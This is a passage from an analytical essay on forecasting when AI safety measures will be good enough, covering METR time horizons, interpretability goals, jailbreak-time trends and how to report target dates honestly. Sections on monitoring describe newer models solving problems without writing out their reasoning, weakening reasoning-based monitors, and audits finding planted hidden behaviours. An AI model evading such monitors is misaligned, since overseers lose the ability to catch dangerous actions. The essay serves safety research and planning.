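*AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026) puts the time horizon at two seconds for GPT-2 and about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, and extrapolates the trend to month-long tasks between 2027 and 2031. Because this forecast has an end point, people can usefully argue about when it will be reached.

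Most of the argument is about the growth rate. A doubling every seven months is growth of about 3.3 times a year. In January 2026 METR added longer tasks and removed flawed ones. *METR time horizons now 10x year* then put the recent rate at about 10 times a year, but predicted a return to slower growth in 2026 or 2027. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* (2026) gives METR's current fit as a doubling every 129 days (95% interval 104 to 158 days), or about seven times a year.

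A horizon of 12 hours in February 2026 would reach 160 hours (one working month) in about June 2027 if it doubled every 129 days, or in about April 2028 if it doubled every seven months, so the choice of fit moves the date by ten months. Reaching 2,000 hours (one working year) would take about 15 months longer, even at the faster rate.

Whether a month is the length that matters is a separate question. METR doesn't say on its page at what horizon a model would become dangerous, and it gives several reasons not to treat the measured horizon as a measure of real-world ability. The tasks are self-contained and have clear success criteria, and agents do worse on messier ones. METR also expects horizons to vary by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable work.

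A threat model could supply the missing end point, for instance an attack that takes a skilled person 40 hours. It would also have to specify how reliable the AI must be. An attacker who can retry undetected may need only a 50% chance of success, whereas one whose first failure alerts the target would need a much higher chance. METR doesn't report a 99% horizon because measuring it accurately would take many more tasks, and they would have to be very short.

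METR also could not reliably confirm with its current tasks that a model had reached a one-month horizon. It warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with these tasks, and a working month is ten times longer. Metavert adds that on tasks longer than eight hours, reviewers rejected as illegitimate at least 16% of the runs first scored as successes.

### The aim for interpretability by 2027

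Amodei also set a dated goal for a safety technique in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (April 2025), where he wrote that Anthropic aimed to reach "interpretability can reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. He said he would also bet strongly that within 5 to 10 years (2030 to 2035), interpretability would become a sophisticated and reliable way to diagnose problems in even very advanced AI. People could easily confuse this prediction with the company's 2027 goal, which was less ambitious.

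Neither came with a metric or a required value. According to the essay, Anthropic had found more than 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, and Amodei thought that even a small model might contain a billion or more concepts. If the number of known features doubled every year, researchers would reach a billion in about five years. But Amodei himself asked what anyone would do with a complete list. A high explained variance wouldn't show that the technique is good enough either, since a dangerous mechanism could be in the small unexplained part.

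A detection rate would be a better test, but the date still depends on what "reliably" and "most" mean. In the AuditBench experiments, an AI agent with the best set of tools found 58% of planted behaviours. If "most" means more than half, audits can already do this for some planted problems, although the best tools in those experiments did not use interpretability. Reducing a 10% chance of a hidden flaw to 0.1% would require a detection rate of about 99.1%.

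Anthropic's more recent goals don't settle which reading is right. In February 2026 it set a goal of having, by that October, alignment assessments in which interpretability would give "meaningful signal beyond behavioral methods alone". It had moderate confidence in achieving the interpretability part and high confidence in the rest. On 19 October Anthropic retired the whole goal in that form while it reconsidered which goals are most effective for alignment. It reported that all its recent system cards include evidence from interpretability, but it gave no detection rate and said it had tested its alignment arguments less extensively than it had intended.

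Interpretability research has also changed direction. Anthropic's team used to focus mainly on fully understanding neural networks but now favours work likely to help with safety within 18 months, according to an update on its priorities from 3 December 2026 (Lindsey, 2026). *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar change at Google DeepMind a year earlier. This may bring the 2027 aim closer, because that aim was to detect problems and didn't require full understanding. But there is no published figure or agreed threshold for meeting it, so Anthropic could reasonably claim success at almost any point.

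Meanwhile, the standard that interpretability has to meet is rising. Developers can partly monitor a model by reading the reasoning it writes before it answers. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning less useful for monitoring than its predecessor's. Suppose, with invented figures, that reading the reasoning and using a detector inside the model each catch 90% of dangerous actions, and that they fail independently. Together they miss 1%. If reading the reasoning caught only 50%, the internal detector would need to catch 98% to keep the combined miss rate at 1%.

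Anthropic's goal for red-teaming was much easier to assess because it included a specific comparison. In February 2026 the company set out to build a jailbreak-finding method at least as good as all its bug bounty participants together by 1 January 2027. It had only moderate confidence in this goal too, but met it nearly three months early with the automated system described above. Anthropic still didn't derive the target from a limit on harm. Matching the bug bounty participants shows that it can find weaknesses faster, but the required ASR depends on what remains after it has fixed them.

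### How much time alignment needs

The same ambiguity affects a larger dispute about slowing AI down. In his September 2026 essay, Amodei argued that spending an extra year or two on alignment before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he added that the right choices could make the risks "very small". Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, replied in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026) that making them very small would take many years of slowdown.

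Part of this disagreement is about how hard alignment is, but "greatly reduce" and "very small" are also different end points, and neither has a number. If each extra year of work halved the risk, two years would cut it to a quarter, which someone could fairly call a great reduction. Cutting it a thousandfold would take about ten years. Amodei and Lifland could therefore agree on the rate of progress and still recommend very different delays, so it would help if each stated the probability of catastrophe he would accept.

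### Hours to find a jailbreak

The UK AI Security Institute's figures on jailbreaks look even more suitable for a trend line. The time needed for a jailbreak rose about 40-fold, from 10 minutes to more than 7 hours, between two models released six months apart. In the invented example, safeguards had to delay attackers by about 165 working days, or 1,320 hours. If the time needed kept growing at the same rate, it would reach 1,320 hours in less than nine months.

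This would be a very poor forecast. It has data from only two models, so the line passes through both points exactly and its error can't be estimated. The growth may have come from one improvement that developers can't repeat every six months. The institute also found that safeguards vary between models and that the gains apply only to certain kinds of harmful request. It writes that its report "should not be read as a forecast".

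The two figures don't measure the same thing either. The institute measured the time experts needed to find a general jailbreak, whereas the 165 days are the delay for novices trying to complete an attack. Comparing them would require converting one into the other and allowing for novices who copy an expert's work. Automation makes the conversion unstable, because a weakness that takes a person weeks to find might take a machine a day. The time an attacker needs could then fall even while the time human testers need keeps rising.

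The figures do show that developers can make jailbreaking much harder in a short time, but they don't show when safeguards will be good enough.

### What a trend can do without a target

Researchers often have good reasons to extrapolate before anyone has derived a required value, such as choosing between techniques. Suppose technique A has an ASR of 2% that halves every year, and technique B has an ASR of 0.5% that halves every three years. B is better today, but if both trends hold, they will be equal at 0.25% after three years, and A will reach any stricter target first. A funder who is sure that the required value is below 0.25% can therefore prefer A without knowing the exact value.

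A trend can also show that a technique has stalled. If an ASR fell from 2% to 1%, then to 0.8% and 0.75%, researchers would have reason to look for a new approach long before they agreed on a target. Similarly, in the fitted curve for sparse autoencoders described earlier, the unexplained share of the variance approaches 18.6% instead of zero as the dictionary grows. Researchers need enough data to see the slowdown. METR notes that fitting a levelling-off curve to the early part of a trend can give very different ceilings.

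A developer can rule out early dates with only a loose bound on the target. In the misuse example, uncertainty in two inputs left a required ASR between 0.11% and 0.000011%. Even the loosest value, 0.11%, is 18 times lower than 2%. If no safeguard of this kind had ever improved by more than ten times in a year, the developer could tell its board that the assistant would not be ready within 12 months, whichever value turned out to be right. A breakthrough could prove this forecast wrong, and safeguards do sometimes improve in jumps, as the 40-fold change in jailbreak time shows. A developer whose plan depends on such a jump should state that assumption in the plan.

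### Reporting a date honestly

The simplest honest report gives a date for each target, so readers can see what they would be accepting. This table uses the earlier example of an ASR that starts at 2% and halves every year. The last two targets include the safety margins calculated for the misuse example.

| What the target achieves | Target ASR | Exposure constant | Exposure grows 20% a year | Exposure grows 50% a year |
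|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing in particular (a round number) | 0.5% | 2.0 years | 2.7 years | 4.8 years |
| Risk is within the limit if the best estimates are right | 0.0011% | 10.8 years | 14.7 years | 26 years |
| Average risk is at the limit | 0.00014% | 13.8 years | 18.7 years | 33 years |
| 97.5% confidence that the risk is within the limit | 0.00002% | 16.6 years | 22.5 years | 40 years |

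A company that published only the top left figure could truthfully say that its trend points to success in two years. If it published the full table, readers could ask why it had chosen 0.5%.

The system would meet the target on these dates, but proving it would take longer. A system exactly at the limit of 0.0011% would nearly always fail a test that makes 270,000 attempts and allows no successes. To have a 74% chance of passing, its true ASR would have to be a tenth of the limit. It would reach that level 3.3 years after reaching the limit, or about 14 years in total.

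A forecaster who can say how likely each target is can give a probability for each date instead. In the misuse example, the required ASR had a 95% chance of being within a factor of 54 of the best estimate. With the ASR halving every year, a 54-fold drop takes 5.8 years, so the date has a 95% chance of falling between 5 and 16.6 years from now. If the forecaster is also unsure of the trend and gives the halving time a 95% chance of being between 10 and 15 months, the range widens only slightly, to between about 4.6 and 17 years, because nearly all the uncertainty about the date comes from the target.

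If exposure stays constant and the errors are roughly normally distributed, the chance that the technique meets the requirement is about 3% after five years, 40% after ten and 91% after fifteen. A developer that wanted a 95% chance would have to plan for 16 years, not the 10.8 that its best estimates suggest. When it updates the forecast, it should record separately how much new test results moved the date and how much changes to the requirement did. Otherwise it could bring the date forward every year by relaxing the requirement, and outsiders would mistake this for technical progress.
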